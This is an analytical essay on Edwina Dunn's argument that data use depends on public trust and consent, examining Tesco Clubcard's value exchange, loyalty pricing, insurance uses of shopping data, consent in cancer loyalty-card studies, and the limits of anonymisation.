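# Edwina Dunn on Trustworthy Data Use, Public Trust and Consent

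## Edwina Dunn's argument and where it was made

Edwina Dunn is a British businesswoman who co-founded dunnhumby, the customer-data firm behind the Tesco supermarket chain's Clubcard. She later helped lead the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body that advised on the governance of data and artificial intelligence. In speeches, interviews and official texts since the mid-2010s, she has argued that organisations can keep using data about people only while the public trusts them. She says they earn that trust by getting permission, explaining what they do and making sure that the people whose data they use benefit. Most of her statements are short, and none of the main ones sets out the whole argument, so any step-by-step version is a reconstruction.

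### Career

Dunn joined CACI, an American software consultancy with a small London office, in 1980. She described her team's work there on census data in an oral history interview, Archives of IT's *Edwina Dunn OBE* (2019). The census came on about 130 magnetic tapes, which nobody had yet combined. The team wrote software that combined them, worked out which households lived within reach of a given shop or branch, and sorted neighbourhoods into types under the name Acorn. Banks and building societies used the results to decide which branches to open or close and where to put cash machines.

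The weakness of census data was that it could be up to ten years old. Companies had much fresher records of their own customers but were throwing them away because storage cost too much. CACI, which was making profits of around 60 per cent, declined to invest in customer data. Clive Humby, Dunn's husband and colleague, resigned over the decision, and CACI dismissed Dunn minutes later. In 1989 the two founded dunnhumby to do the work themselves.

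In the mid-1990s Tesco asked dunnhumby to analyse a trial of what became Clubcard, the loyalty card that rewards shoppers and records what they buy. Tesco launched it nationally in February 1995. Other retailers, including Kroger in the United States, later became clients, and the firm eventually worked in 25 countries. Tesco took a majority stake in 2001 and bought the couple's last 10 per cent at the end of 2010, according to Decision Marketing's *Dunn: Most retail AI efforts are doomed due to poor data*. City A.M.'s *Dunnhumby founder Edwina Dunn on Tesco Clubcard, selling up* put the founders' proceeds at more than £100m.

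Dunn then moved to Starcount, a company that analysed social media. When she lectured at Oxford in 2014, the Oxford Internet Institute (2014) said Starcount tracked 1.7 billion people across 12 social networks. In 2015 she launched The Female Lead, a charity that publicises women's achievements (*Edwina Dunn in seven*, Research Live, 2020). She has since connected that cause to data, writing in her farewell post for the CDEI that today's biases must not shape the technologies of the future (Dunn, *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, 2023).

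Dunn held public offices during the same period. According to the government's biography, *Edwina Dunn OBE*, she joined the CDEI's board in November 2018 and became deputy chair in November 2020. She chaired its advisory board from September 2021 and announced her departure in January 2023. She was also an independent commissioner of the Geospatial Commission, the government's expert committee on location data.

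### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government announced the CDEI in the 2017 Autumn Budget and set it up the next year with three staff. By 2021 it had 46 staff and an annual budget of £4.5m, according to the two-year review by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021). It could advise but had no power to regulate. Its two largest early studies covered online targeting and bias in decisions about people that algorithms make or shape. It later turned to practical projects and worked with the Cabinet Office to write a standard that helps public bodies tell citizens which algorithmic tools they use and why. Dunn's priorities as chair were more work with private companies, access to better data, and diversity.

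The CDEI no longer exists under any name. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit because, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, the new name described its mission more accurately. A minister later told Parliament that the remit had stayed the same, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). By then the department had already split the unit up. According to the unit's last blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the algorithmic transparency staff moved to the Government Digital Service, the staff working on AI assurance (independent checks on AI systems) to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the researchers on public attitudes to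 a digital inclusion team.

Then in July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Government Digital Service moves to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI strategy and public sector AI adoption move to the Cabinet Office. The transparency work has presumably gone with the Digital Service and the assurance work with AI strategy, but that is a guess from the chart. In August Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, was still asking where individual teams would go. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quoted her complaint that the distribution "remains unconfirmed" by ministers. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think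 tank, Dunlop objected that the new AI minister answers to two departments, neither of which hosts the Digital Service. If the guess is right, the officials who promote AI in public services and the officials who make sure citizens are told about it now have different ministers.

### Where Dunn made the argument

Dunn has spoken for herself on some occasions and for a public body on others, and the two kinds of statement deserve different weight. Her fullest early remarks, made at the opening of a Science Museum exhibition on big data, are quoted in Microsoft's *UK must only use personal data for greater good* (2016). Microsoft chose the quotations, and it had a stake in data use and part-sponsored the exhibition, but they still include a plain demand for control and permission. The 2014 Oxford lecture is weaker evidence of her views because its announcement gives only the topic, which was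 how to balance consumer and business interests in personal data.

Two texts from Dunn's years in office are mainly the Geospatial Commission's work. The first is a press quote, carried by Research Live (2021), about the Commission's December 2021 report on public attitudes to location data. In the wording given in Government Transformation's *Geospatial Commission releases report on location data ethics*, Dunn welcomed the report as one of the first of its kind, which adds nothing to the argument. The second, the foreword to the Commission's *Building public confidence in location data* (2022), is much more substantial. But its phrase "making the impossible insights of yesterday, possible today" is repeated word for word in the body of the paper, so officials may well have drafted both. Dunn's signature is good evidence that she accepted the foreword's view, but not that she came to it by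 herself.

The farewell post of January 2023 falls somewhere between. Dunn wrote it in the first person and drew on thirty years of work, but it appeared on the CDEI's blog and was partly meant to celebrate the CDEI. By 2025 she had left and was talking mostly to the retail trade. That January *The Retail Bulletin* interviewed her about AI in shops. A law firm's podcast took up the same theme soon after, and is transcribed in Pinsent Masons' *Retailers don’t have good enough data to exploit AI*. Her newest interview is on a personal finance podcast. Walker (2026) reports in *Two-tier pricing system is fair, Tesco Clubcard founder says* that she defended charging cardholders less than other shoppers, and also worried that AI relies on historically biased data in which women are underrepresented.

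| Date | Occasion and audience | Dunn's role at the time | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2014 | Oxford Internet Institute lecture for students, faculty and friends | Chief executive, Starcount | Personal |
| July 2016 | Science Museum exhibition opening, via Microsoft | Chief executive, Starcount | Personal |
| 17 December 2019 | Oral history for Archives of IT | CDEI board member, Geospatial commissioner | Personal |
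| December 2021 | Press quote in Research Live | Geospatial commissioner, interim CDEI chair | Official |
| 22 June 2022 | Foreword to *Building public confidence in location data*, for organisations that use such data | Geospatial commissioner, interim CDEI chair | Official |
| 24 January 2023 | Farewell post by Dunn for readers of the CDEI's blog | Outgoing chair of the CDEI's advisory board | Personal, on an official site |
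| January 2025 | *Retail Bulletin* interview for the retail trade, via Decision Marketing | Founder of The Female Lead | Personal |
| Early 2025 | Pinsent Masons podcast for a business law audience | Founder of The Female Lead | Personal |
| 2 December 2026 | MoneyWeek podcast on personal finance, via Walker | Founder of The Female Lead | Personal |

### The argument in steps

Joined together, the statements give four premises.

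1. Data about people can do those people a great deal of good. Dunn states this outright.
2. That good depends on continued access to data. Dunn says that good results need good data; the word "continued" is an inference.
3. Access depends on public trust. This is an inference from what Dunn says in her own voice, though the 2022 foreword comes close to it.
4. Trust lasts only where people have given permission, know what happens to the data and can see that they benefit. Dunn or the foreword states each part somewhere. The "only", and the joining of the parts into one condition, are inferences.

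It follows that an organisation that wants the good in the first premise has to meet the conditions in the fourth.

The first premise is ambiguous about who benefits. In the farewell post, Dunn mentions savings for shoppers and new drugs found with AI in the same sentence. A voucher goes to the shopper whose purchases the retailer recorded, but a patient whose records help to find a drug may never need it. At the Science Museum, Dunn spoke of "the greater good" and of collective advantage, so she clearly counts benefits to other people too. This makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy, because a benefit to strangers is much less visible than money off the shopping.

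Dunn's business experience is the best support for the second premise. She left census work because the data was stale, and on the Pinsent Masons podcast she said that most retailers will get little from AI because their customers buy too rarely and too narrowly to reveal much. But she doesn't think more data is always better. In the Archives of IT interview she said that a lot of data has no value, and gave the example of cameras that follow shoppers round the aisles, which are expensive and intrusive when the till receipt already contains the interesting part. So the premise is about access to the right data and doesn't justify collecting everything.

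The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support in Dunn's own words. Her nearest statement is that we can realise the benefits only by "using data wisely and responsibly, thereby earning the trust of the public". Read strictly, this makes responsible use the necessary condition and trust a result of it. *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), a post by the management of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation introducing its new advisory board, which included Dunn, contains the missing claim that without trust, consumers will be less likely to use new technologies or share the data that developers need. Neither the 2016 speech, as Microsoft reported it, nor the 2019 interview contains this claim. Dunn may have adopted it from the Centre.

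It is also an empirical claim, and it holds better in some cases than in others. A shopper who distrusts Tesco can leave the card at home. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation points out in its two-year review that people can opt out of a commercial service but generally not out of essential public ones. For example, the law obliges households to fill in the census, which Dunn analysed at CACI, whether or not they trust the government. A public body can still lose its data through distrust if Parliament or the courts intervene, but this is slower and much less certain than a customer opting out.

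If the third premise fails, part of Dunn's position still holds. At the Science Museum she said that people don't want others to use their data without permission "because it impacts our lives so significantly". That reason doesn't depend on the need to keep data flowing, so it would apply even to an organisation with a guaranteed supply.

The parts of the fourth premise come from different sources. The demand for permission dates from 2016, while the demands for transparency and for benefits that organisations state clearly and then stick to come from the 2022 foreword. The 2025 podcast supports the part about benefit, because Dunn warned there that AI could become "another layer of dispassionate financial ambition", with the customer forgotten. Florian Traub, a lawyer at the firm, mentioned trust in the podcast, but Dunn did not. Some of what Dunn says about her trade fits awkwardly with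 the premise. In 2020 she told Research Live that data science "is all about nudge behaviour", that is, about steering what people do. This can benefit the people being steered, but it can equally benefit only the retailer.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people have towards someone, and trustworthiness is whether that person deserves it. Either can exist without the other. A family may take its car to the same garage for twenty years and never doubt the mechanic, who bills them for parts he doesn't fit. A careful and honest dentist may take over a practice from one who lost his licence, and find that the patients stay away because they don't trust her.

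The third premise requires only trust, since people who believe that a company treats their data well will hand it over even if they are wrong, as the family does with its car. By writing of "earning" trust, Dunn assumes that trust follows good conduct. It sometimes does, but where people cannot see the conduct, a company can keep its access to their data by looking responsible. A good advertising campaign might also achieve the foreword's aim of winning "the hearts and minds" of those who share location data.

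Some way for outsiders to check would connect the two. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation review, Roger Taylor, the CDEI's first chair, compared AI assurance to the checks that are normal in accountancy and said it lets people understand whether systems are trustworthy. Dunn backed the assurance programme as chair, though in the farewell post she presents it mainly as help for innovation and an industry that could be worth billions of pounds to the UK.

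## What shoppers gave and received through Tesco Clubcard

In a value exchange, a person gives data in return for a reward or service. Its fairness depends on at least four things: how large the reward is, whether the person knows what they are handing over and why, whether they can refuse without losing much, and how much other people make from the data. Clubcard is the obvious case to assess this way because Dunn helped build it, long before she advised other organisations on keeping the public's trust.

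In her longest account of Clubcard, a 2019 interview with Archives of IT, Dunn describes it as "thanking" customers rather than as a value exchange. A shop that thanks people is rewarding their custom, so nobody asks whether the reward is a fair return for their data. But shops could thank customers without learning anything about them, and had done so for decades with Green Shield Stamps, paper stamps that people collected and exchanged for rewards. Clubcard also recorded what each member bought.

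### The trial and the penny in the pound

Tesco devised the card and was already testing it when it approached dunnhumby. In 2019 Dunn couldn't remember whether the trial covered nine stores or thirteen, but in The Retail Bulletin's *Celebrating a data revolutionary* in January 2025 she said nine. Members got back a penny for every pound they spent. Simon Hay, who later ran dunnhumby, recalled that Tesco was about to spend £100m on rewards and wanted to know whether they would bring in new business. The trial recorded every item in every basket, and nobody at Tesco had the tools to analyse that much data. dunnhumby worked on it for three months in 1994 and told the board that shoppers who got the reward came back more often and spent more.

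Dunn says her firm proved this "unequivocally". She doesn't say whom it compared the members with, which matters because people who take a loyalty card may already have meant to shop there more. The board was convinced anyway, and Tesco printed 16 million cards for the national launch.

The tills sent their records overnight, but for some years dunnhumby could analyse only groups of products, once a week, on a tenth of the data. That was enough to compare frozen food with fresh but not Coke with Pepsi. In Computer Weekly's *Clubcard at 30*, Hay explained that a 1 per cent sample was enough to study Tesco's Saturday shoppers as a whole, while a single store needed 10 per cent. Analysts sorted members into overlapping segments, and each member's combination of segments determined which vouchers came in the post. By 1997, within three years of the trial, each member received a separate set of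 coupons.

### Fifty pounds and sixty billion

A household that spent £5,000 a year at Tesco got £50 back. Dunn estimates that Clubcard and dunnhumby brought Tesco an extra £60bn of sales over ten years. Comparing these figures exaggerates how one-sided the trade was, because the first is what one household got back in a year and the second is a whole company's sales over a decade.

Only a small share of sales is profit. Supermarkets make a gross margin of about 20 per cent on groceries, and 3 to 4 per cent after running costs, according to estimates in *Loyalty pricing in the groceries sector* (2024), a review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. At those recent margins, £60bn of sales would leave an operating profit of about £1.8bn to £2.4bn. For the single household, Tesco recovers its £50 if £250 of the £5,000 would otherwise have gone to a rival, because a 20 per cent margin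 on £250 is £50. A family that moved £250 of its shopping from Sainsbury's to Tesco got its food and £50 as well, so the loser was Sainsbury's. The family did less well if the coupons persuaded it to buy things it didn't need.

Dunn also says that Clubcard helped to double Tesco's market share in less than three years. Both trade accounts repeat this without an independent figure, and it fits badly with her £60bn. If Hay's £100m was the cost of one year's rewards, at 1 per cent it implies about £10bn of spending a year. Doubling that would add another £10bn a year, or £70bn over the seven years after the third, which is already more than £60bn. Either the share didn't double that fast or a good part of the growth had other causes, such as new stores. It is safest to treat the doubling as Dunn's recollection.

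### What dunnhumby sold to brands

After Tesco took a majority stake in dunnhumby in 2001, most British retailers wouldn't work with the firm, so it expanded abroad. It paid for much of this expansion by selling what it learned from Clubcard to the manufacturers of goods Tesco sold. They used an online tool called The Shop, which hid customers' personal details but let a drinks company see what sort of shopper preferred Coke, Pepsi or a cherry-flavoured version of either. According to The Retail Bulletin, this business came to supply 80 per cent of dunnhumby's revenue. People who joined Clubcard in 1995 therefore signed up before dunnhumby developed the business that became its main source of income.

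The data also helped Tesco negotiate with suppliers. Dunn told Archives of IT that manufacturers used to have the big research departments, while retailers often went "blind into negotiations" over supply. After Clubcard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever found that Tesco had more powerful data than they did.

Shoppers could see their points and vouchers. They might have guessed from a voucher for Coke that Coca-Cola had some part in the scheme, but not that manufacturers were paying for analysis of their shopping. Woodgate, in *Is retail the next sector to be hit by a privacy scandal?*, summarises a 2023 discussion at the Data Ethics Club, many of whose members work with data for a living. They doubted that the discounts were a fair exchange, because shoppers don't know what their data is worth or who ends up with it. Some hadn't realised how much data supermarkets collect from the choice of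 a lunchtime meal deal.

Supermarkets describe these uses in their privacy policies. The CMA examined whether they were open enough about data and found no consumer-law concerns, according to MyVoucherCodes' *CMA confirms supermarket loyalty prices deliver real savings*. But the CMA left data protection law to another regulator and didn't assess the supermarkets' contracts with the firms that receive the data.

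Brands pay less per shopper than the 80 per cent suggests. The CMA reports that dunnhumby had revenue of £267m and an operating profit of £28.8m in its 2023 financial year, and estimates that Clubcard has 36.3 million members. Even if all that revenue came from members' data, it would be about £7 a member, and the true figure is lower because dunnhumby has clients abroad. This leaves out what Tesco earns by selling targeted advertising, a business with gross margins of around 80 per cent. Still, the sales to brands are poor evidence that members sold their data too cheaply, and much better evidence that they didn't know what they were selling.

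### Two limits on collection and targeting

Dunn says dunnhumby did not track shoppers round the aisles, which she called intrusive but also expensive. She also cites cost to explain why dunnhumby analysed samples rather than whole datasets. As computers improved, dunnhumby went on to process every purchase daily. The cost objection to tracking also weakens as tracking becomes cheaper. The CMA reports that supermarkets can now record what loyalty scheme members search for online and how long they spend on each page. This is close to following them round the aisles. Of Dunn's two objections, only intrusiveness would still apply, and she mentions it in a single word.

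The other limit came out of a dispute with Coca-Cola, which wanted dunnhumby to send coupons to people who bought Pepsi. dunnhumby insisted that brands could send offers only to their existing customers, and Dunn recalls "a big fight" over it. The rule stopped companies from using purchase records to find and win over a rival's customers, so it protected Pepsi at least as much as the people who drank it. It is less clear whether the rule helped shoppers. A Pepsi drinker might have been glad of cheap Coke. And in Dunn's example of an acceptable offer, someone who usually bought six would get two free for buying twelve, so a loyal customer had to double their usual order to get the reward.

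### Agreement or resignation

The CMA commissioned a survey of 2,439 grocery shoppers and found that 97 per cent belonged to at least one supermarket loyalty scheme, such as Clubcard. Marketers often read such figures as approval of what they call a "value exchange". But Joseph Turow, who studies communication at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that many people hand over data because they have given up on controlling it.

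Turow, Hennessy and Draper first made the argument in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, using a 2015 telephone survey of American internet users. They counted respondents as resigned if the respondents agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little. Interviewers also asked whether respondents would let their usual supermarket collect information about all their purchases in return for discounts. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues repeated these questions in a 2022 survey, conducted mostly online, for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023).

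| | 2015 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Adults questioned | 1,506 | 2,014 |
| Resigned | 58% | 74% |
| Would accept the supermarket's offer | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would accept | 57% | 81% |
| Believe such trades are fair, among those who would accept | 32% | 50% |

In 2015, people who took the offer were no more resigned than everyone else. Turow and colleagues report a correlation of -0.01 between resignation and acceptance, so the results don't show that resignation makes people accept. Belief that such trades are fair predicted acceptance much better, with a correlation of 0.56. Turow and colleagues argue only that more of the people who accepted were resigned than believed in the trade. In 2022 there was some link, since 81 per cent of those who accepted were resigned, against about 68 per cent of the rest, a figure worked back from the published totals. But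 the percentages also mean that at least 31 per cent of those who accepted were both resigned and content with the trade in principle. Someone can dislike having so little control over marketers and still think money off the shopping is a decent bargain.

In another result from 2015, acceptance fell when interviewers said what the supermarket might work out from the purchases, from 43 per cent to 33 per cent for whether the person bought low-fat food, 21 per cent for the family's health and 19 per cent for racial or ethnic background. This is hard for a defender of Clubcard to answer, because dunnhumby's whole business was sorting customers by what their shopping revealed. Nearly half of those surveyed also wrongly believed that American law required a supermarket to get permission before selling information about their food purchases. The questions were hypothetical, though, and hearing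 a list of sensitive guesses over the telephone may make people warier than they would be if offered a real discount.

In Britain, the CMA asked 1,014 people why they hadn't joined the loyalty scheme at a supermarket they used regularly, and only 7 per cent mentioned not wanting to share personal data. This doesn't show whether shoppers are content to share their data or resigned to it, because both groups would rarely give that answer.

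### Member-only prices

In 1995 a shopper who refused a Clubcard gave up a penny in the pound and some vouchers. Refusing costs much more now because of loyalty pricing, in which a shop charges members less than other customers for the same product. Tesco began using it widely in September 2020, on about 200 products, and had extended it to around 8,000 by the end of 2023. By October 2024 all its price promotions on single items were for members only.

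Products on loyalty promotions made up about 22 per cent of grocery revenue at the five supermarkets the CMA studied, and the average saving on them was 17 to 25 per cent, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. As a rough estimate, a household that spends £5,000 a year would buy £1,100 of its groceries at member prices. Without a card, it would pay about £225 to £370 more for the same goods at the same shop, several times the original £50 reward. In the regulator's survey, 72 per cent said loyalty prices made them feel they had to join schemes to save money. Keeping lower prices for members seemed unfair to 43 per cent, while 30 per cent disagreed.

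Tesco's defenders can reply that shoppers are not charged extra for refusing a card. The CMA (2024) concluded that members can "almost always" make a genuine saving on the usual price. It checked around 50,000 products and found genuine savings on 92 per cent, according to Retail Gazette's *Supermarket loyalty schemes offer genuine savings, regulator confirms*. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Loyalty pricing ‘generally does offer savings’ for shoppers* reported that customers without a card generally pay the same during a promotion as in the weeks before and after it. Yet 55 per cent of shoppers believed that supermarkets raised the non-member price.

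The disagreement is about what to compare the non-member price with. A person without a card pays no more than the usual price. But the CMA also observed that supermarkets were replacing other promotions with loyalty ones. So although the usual price is genuine, people without a card have lost discounts that were once open to everyone, and now pay full price for the shampoo unless they hand over data.

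Shoppers without a Clubcard can still go elsewhere, and the regulator found that loyalty prices aren't always the cheapest on offer. But they have fewer alternatives now that nearly every major British supermarket has member prices, according to a 2026 article in The Grocer. Some people who want to join can't. In 2024 Tesco, Lidl and Waitrose appeared to shut out under-18s, and Simmonds reports in *Supermarkets urged to widen access to cheaper loyalty prices* that the CMA backed calls by the consumer group Which? to stop excluding certain shoppers. Walker reported that Dunn thinks two-tier pricing is fair. But she also wants people's permission for the use of their data, and that permission means less when refusing costs a family £300 a year than when it cost £50.

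### From thanks to personal offers

Shoppers' opinions of loyalty schemes are mixed. *How to keep hold of your customers* (2025), published by dunnhumby, the firm Dunn founded, quotes a finding that about half of UK shoppers think the schemes benefit retailers more than customers. The trade can still be fair, since both sides can gain even if one gains more. The Grocer cites American Express research in which 80 per cent of UK consumers said they were more likely to use personalised offers than generic ones. Such offers can also make people spend more. In Europe, 23 per cent of shoppers told dunnhumby that one had led them to make an unplanned purchase.

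Supermarkets are now moving from member prices towards personalised offers, and their advisers say the reason is commercial. Peter Denby, whose company HyperFinity works with Asda, told The Grocer that discounts for people who would have bought anyway are "the single biggest commercial leak" in British loyalty schemes. He would give nothing to customers with little loyalty who are going to leave regardless. Sarah Jarvis of Eagle Eye, which works with Tesco, distinguishes "thank and reward" offers from "stretch" offers, which pay people to change their habits and bring in most of the extra money. By Denby's reasoning, Clubcard's original reward of a penny in the pound was mostly wasted, because every member received it whether or not it changed what they did.

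The penny let shoppers work out what they were getting and see that their neighbours got the same. Personal offers take away that advantage, and they can leave shoppers worse off overall even when most of them pay less. Speakers at an Oxford symposium described a pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter in which over 60 per cent of customers gained from personalised prices, but customers' total benefit fell by 23 per cent (Centre for Competition Law and Policy, *Trends in Retail Competition*, 2026). The panel couldn't say how a shop should disclose personalised pricing, and thought it plainly impractical to tell customers that they are paying more than most because of what the seller has inferred about them.

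## Consent, anonymity and the reuse of personal data

In her 2016 speech at the Science Museum, Dunn said we need "much more control" once data becomes personal. Her example, as Microsoft reported it, was linking someone's shopping basket or smart fridge to their exercise, wearable device and health records. The result might be better advice on exercise or a warning about excess. Dunn said people might or might not like this, then asked how insurers would view the data.

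The example involves secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A shop records a sale to work out the bill and add the points. An insurer's later use of that record to judge the shopper's health would be a secondary use. Consent is permission from a person who knows what others will do with the data and is free to refuse. By that definition, a shopper who agreed to the shop's use of the record for points has not consented to the insurer's use of it.

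### Groceries and car insurance

Supermarkets sell insurance themselves, and their practices soon answered Dunn's question. Tesco used Clubcard data to offer discounts of up to 25 per cent on car, home and pet insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Supermarkets Analyze Customers’ Shopping Habits to Price Insurance Products* (2017). Sainsbury's looked for people who shopped at regular times, on the theory that people who plan ahead drive more carefully. Paul Bernal, a privacy expert at the University of East Anglia, doubted that shoppers realised what they were signing up to, "if they even read the terms and conditions at all".

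*Tesco taps into Clubcard data for insurance opportunities* (Visavadia, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Tesco was using insights from roughly 24 million Clubcard customers to find gaps in the insurance market and launch new products. Tesco's *Privacy and cookies policy* (2026) states that all Clubcard customers get a discount from Tesco Insurance, but that its size varies and that scores based partly on how they shop can affect their terms. The insurer looks for cards that match the applicant's surname and address, and aims to use the one with the highest household spending. An applicant's price may therefore depend on another household member's shopping.

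Tesco mostly doesn't rely on consent for these uses. Dunn's demand for permission is stricter than data protection law, which also lets a company use personal data for its "legitimate interests" if it weighs them against the rights of the people concerned. Tesco Insurance's *Insurance Privacy Policy* gives legitimate interests as the basis for analysing Clubcard data, and the customer's contract as the basis for quotations. Customers can object to uses that rest on legitimate interests, but only if they know about them.

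Tesco says that it uses Clubcard data only to lower insurance prices, never to raise them or to refuse an application. This gives customers some protection, but less than it seems to. Suppose the standard premium is £500, and one customer gets 25 per cent off while another gets 5 per cent off because of how their households shop. The second customer pays £100 more, yet Tesco can truthfully call both prices discounts.

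### A warning about salt

In September 2024, Ken Murphy, Tesco's chief executive, suggested a use closer to Dunn's example. Artificial intelligence could track a customer's Clubcard purchases, detect that they contained 250 per cent of the recommended daily allowance of salt, and suggest substitutes. Tesco stressed that it wasn't currently looking at introducing this (Clarke, 2024, *Tesco ‘could use Clubcard data to nudge customers towards healthier choices’*). When The Retail Bulletin took up the idea in January 2025, Dunn said she would "never bet against Tesco to deliver with AI". Her comment was about Tesco's ability to do it, and the published interview includes no comment from her on whether shoppers should give permission first.

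Tesco might not need to ask customers for consent, because it already uses shopping habits to personalise its offers and services on the basis of legitimate interests. It promises a clear explanation whenever it collects health information. But grocery purchases become health information only when someone analyses them, for example by adding up the salt, and it is unclear how Tesco would treat the result. Someone who joined its loyalty scheme for points has at most accepted that Tesco will study their shopping, and hasn't asked it to assess their diet.

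The best argument for warning customers is that it would help them. Henry Dimbleby, who led the government's food strategy, told the BBC that companies already use people's data to change their behaviour, often for the worse. But he also described a supermarket that made baskets healthier in five stores, all of which became less profitable. So a retailer that can calculate a customer's salt intake has a commercial reason to keep selling them crisps.

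Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, welcomed the idea but wanted customers to choose which data to give and to state their own goals. Someone may care more about the bill than about salt. Her proposal comes closer to consent than an opt-out would, because the shopper decides what the analysis is for. It would still need limits on who sees the result, since a life insurer would be interested in the same salt figure.

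### Asking for the records

Researchers at Imperial College London designed a study that asks women for consent before reusing their shopping records. They suspected that women with undiagnosed ovarian cancer often treat its vague symptoms with painkillers and indigestion remedies before they see a doctor. The delay matters because five-year survival is 93 per cent for women diagnosed at the earliest stage and 20 per cent for those diagnosed at the latest. In their protocol, *Cancer Loyalty Card Study (CLOCS)*, Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2020) planned to compare up to six years of loyalty-card purchases by 500 women with the disease and 500 without it. Each woman would consent separately to taking part and to the team requesting her records from the retailers. She could withdraw later and have her data deleted.

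Brewer, Chadeau-Hyam and colleagues (2023) recruited 182 patients and 427 other women for the *Cancer Loyalty Card Study (CLOCS)*. Only 160 of the 427 supplied enough proof of identity for the team to request their records. After exclusions and matching, the main analysis compared 153 patients with 77 women without cancer, many of whom were each matched to several patients.

Brewer, Hirst and colleagues (2023) found in *Association Between Purchase of Over-the-Counter Medications and Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis* that, eight months before diagnosis, ovarian cancer patients had 2.9 times the odds of buying both painkillers and indigestion remedies. This is promising but far from reliable enough to use as a warning. Among women who bought any indigestion remedies, the best measure based on those purchases would rank a random patient above a random healthy woman 65 per cent of the time, compared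 with 50 per cent by guessing. After the team adjusted for contraceptive pill use and household size, buying both remedies was no longer associated with a significant increase in risk.

*Cancer loyalty card study-2 (CLOCS-2)* (Toopchiani, Codling and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study that began recruiting in February 2026. It aims to enrol 2,900 people and cover ten cancers, using records from Tesco and Boots. Participants can now log in to their Tesco account and tell the company to release their purchase records, so they no longer have to upload a passport. If the card belongs to someone else in the household, that person must sign up too, or the researchers will not request the shopping data. The researchers would therefore need the same father's agreement to use his Clubcard data if his daughter volunteered, although his agreement is not needed when she wants to insure her car.

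Far fewer people share their loyalty card data for research than have a card. In the pilot, *Self-Care Behaviors of Ovarian Cancer Patients Before Their Diagnosis*, 18 of the 70 patients invited agreed to take part. In a later survey of 101 women, *Using Shopping Data to Improve the Diagnosis of Ovarian Cancer*, 91 had loyalty cards but only 29 left contact details so that they could share the data. Many of the others had reasons other than principle, as some had no card or thought their purchases irrelevant, and the patients in the pilot had more pressing concerns. Still, having a loyalty card is poor evidence that someone agrees to the use of their data in medical research, let alone in insurance scoring.

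Low take-up also makes the research worse, because small groups of volunteers may not be typical. One alternative is to remove the names and study everyone without asking for consent. In 2016 Dunn wanted health data to be "shared anonymously", so it matters how well anonymity works.

### From neighbourhoods to individual trails

The census work at CACI protected privacy in a way that Clubcard did not, because Acorn described whole neighbourhoods. A bank could learn that a district was full of young families without learning who lived at number 12. Clubcard produces a separate record of purchases for each card, often over many years, and removing the name leaves that record intact. Tesco calls data pseudonymised when a code replaces the name, and anonymous only when it has removed enough information that nobody can be identified.

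The best-known test of such trails is *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), which used three months of credit card records, without names, for 1.1 million people. Knowing the place and time of four purchases was enough to single out 90 per cent of them. Knowing the prices as well raised the risk by 22 per cent on average. Making the data coarser gave little protection. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) reports that when the researchers shifted dates by 15 days, ten purchases still singled out 80 per cent of people.

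Critics replied that a record can be unique without anyone knowing whose it is. In the supplementary materials (2015) to their comment, they call the study's measure, "unicity", a new word for ordinary uniqueness and complain about the bold media claims that followed. The comment's title, *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, suggests that they see proper anonymisation as the remedy. One standard method makes records less detailed until each matches several others. The objection has some merit, since an outsider with a unique trail still needs other information to put a name to it.

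That information can be easy to find. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how researchers identified an Australian state politician, Mr Carbines, in released travel-card data by using three of his tweets. The card's type marked its owner as a member of parliament, but the researchers showed that the tweets would have been enough even if he had used an ordinary card. They also identified a weakness in blurring. If someone is known to match one of five records, and all five include a trip to the same clinic, an observer learns that the person went there without knowing which record is theirs.

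Health records are exposed in the same way. *Health Data in an Open World* argues that if an Australian paid for even a few doctor's visits by credit card, their bank could probably find them in health records that the government had released without names. The critics could still say that the government should have anonymised the records better. But better anonymisation usually means less detail, and the cancer researchers needed to know when each packet of indigestion tablets was bought.

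By 2019 Dunn had reached a similar conclusion, telling Archives of IT that "you can't totally protect individuals any more on anonymity" and that encryption couldn't do it either. Encryption keeps out people who lack the key, but doesn't limit what the company with the key does with the data. Protection would therefore have to come from rules about permitted uses, which she described as "some kind of, you can and you can't". This was a change from 2016, when she spoke of sharing health data anonymously as though anonymity were enough protection.

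### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Dunn sounded more hopeful in her farewell post of January 2023. She praised privacy-enhancing technologies, for which the CDEI had launched prize challenges with the US government, and wrote that they let innovators train AI models on sensitive data "while preserving the privacy of individuals". These technologies include federated learning, in which each hospital or bank trains a model on its own records and sends out only the adjustments to the model. Other methods let two companies compare customer lists without either seeing the other's. Tesco says some of its advertising works this way.

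Differential privacy offers the most exact promise. A program adds random noise to its results, so that nobody can tell much from them about whether a particular person was in the data. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the program and ε (epsilon) measures how much can leak. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data makes any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. A smaller ε means more privacy but noisier answers.

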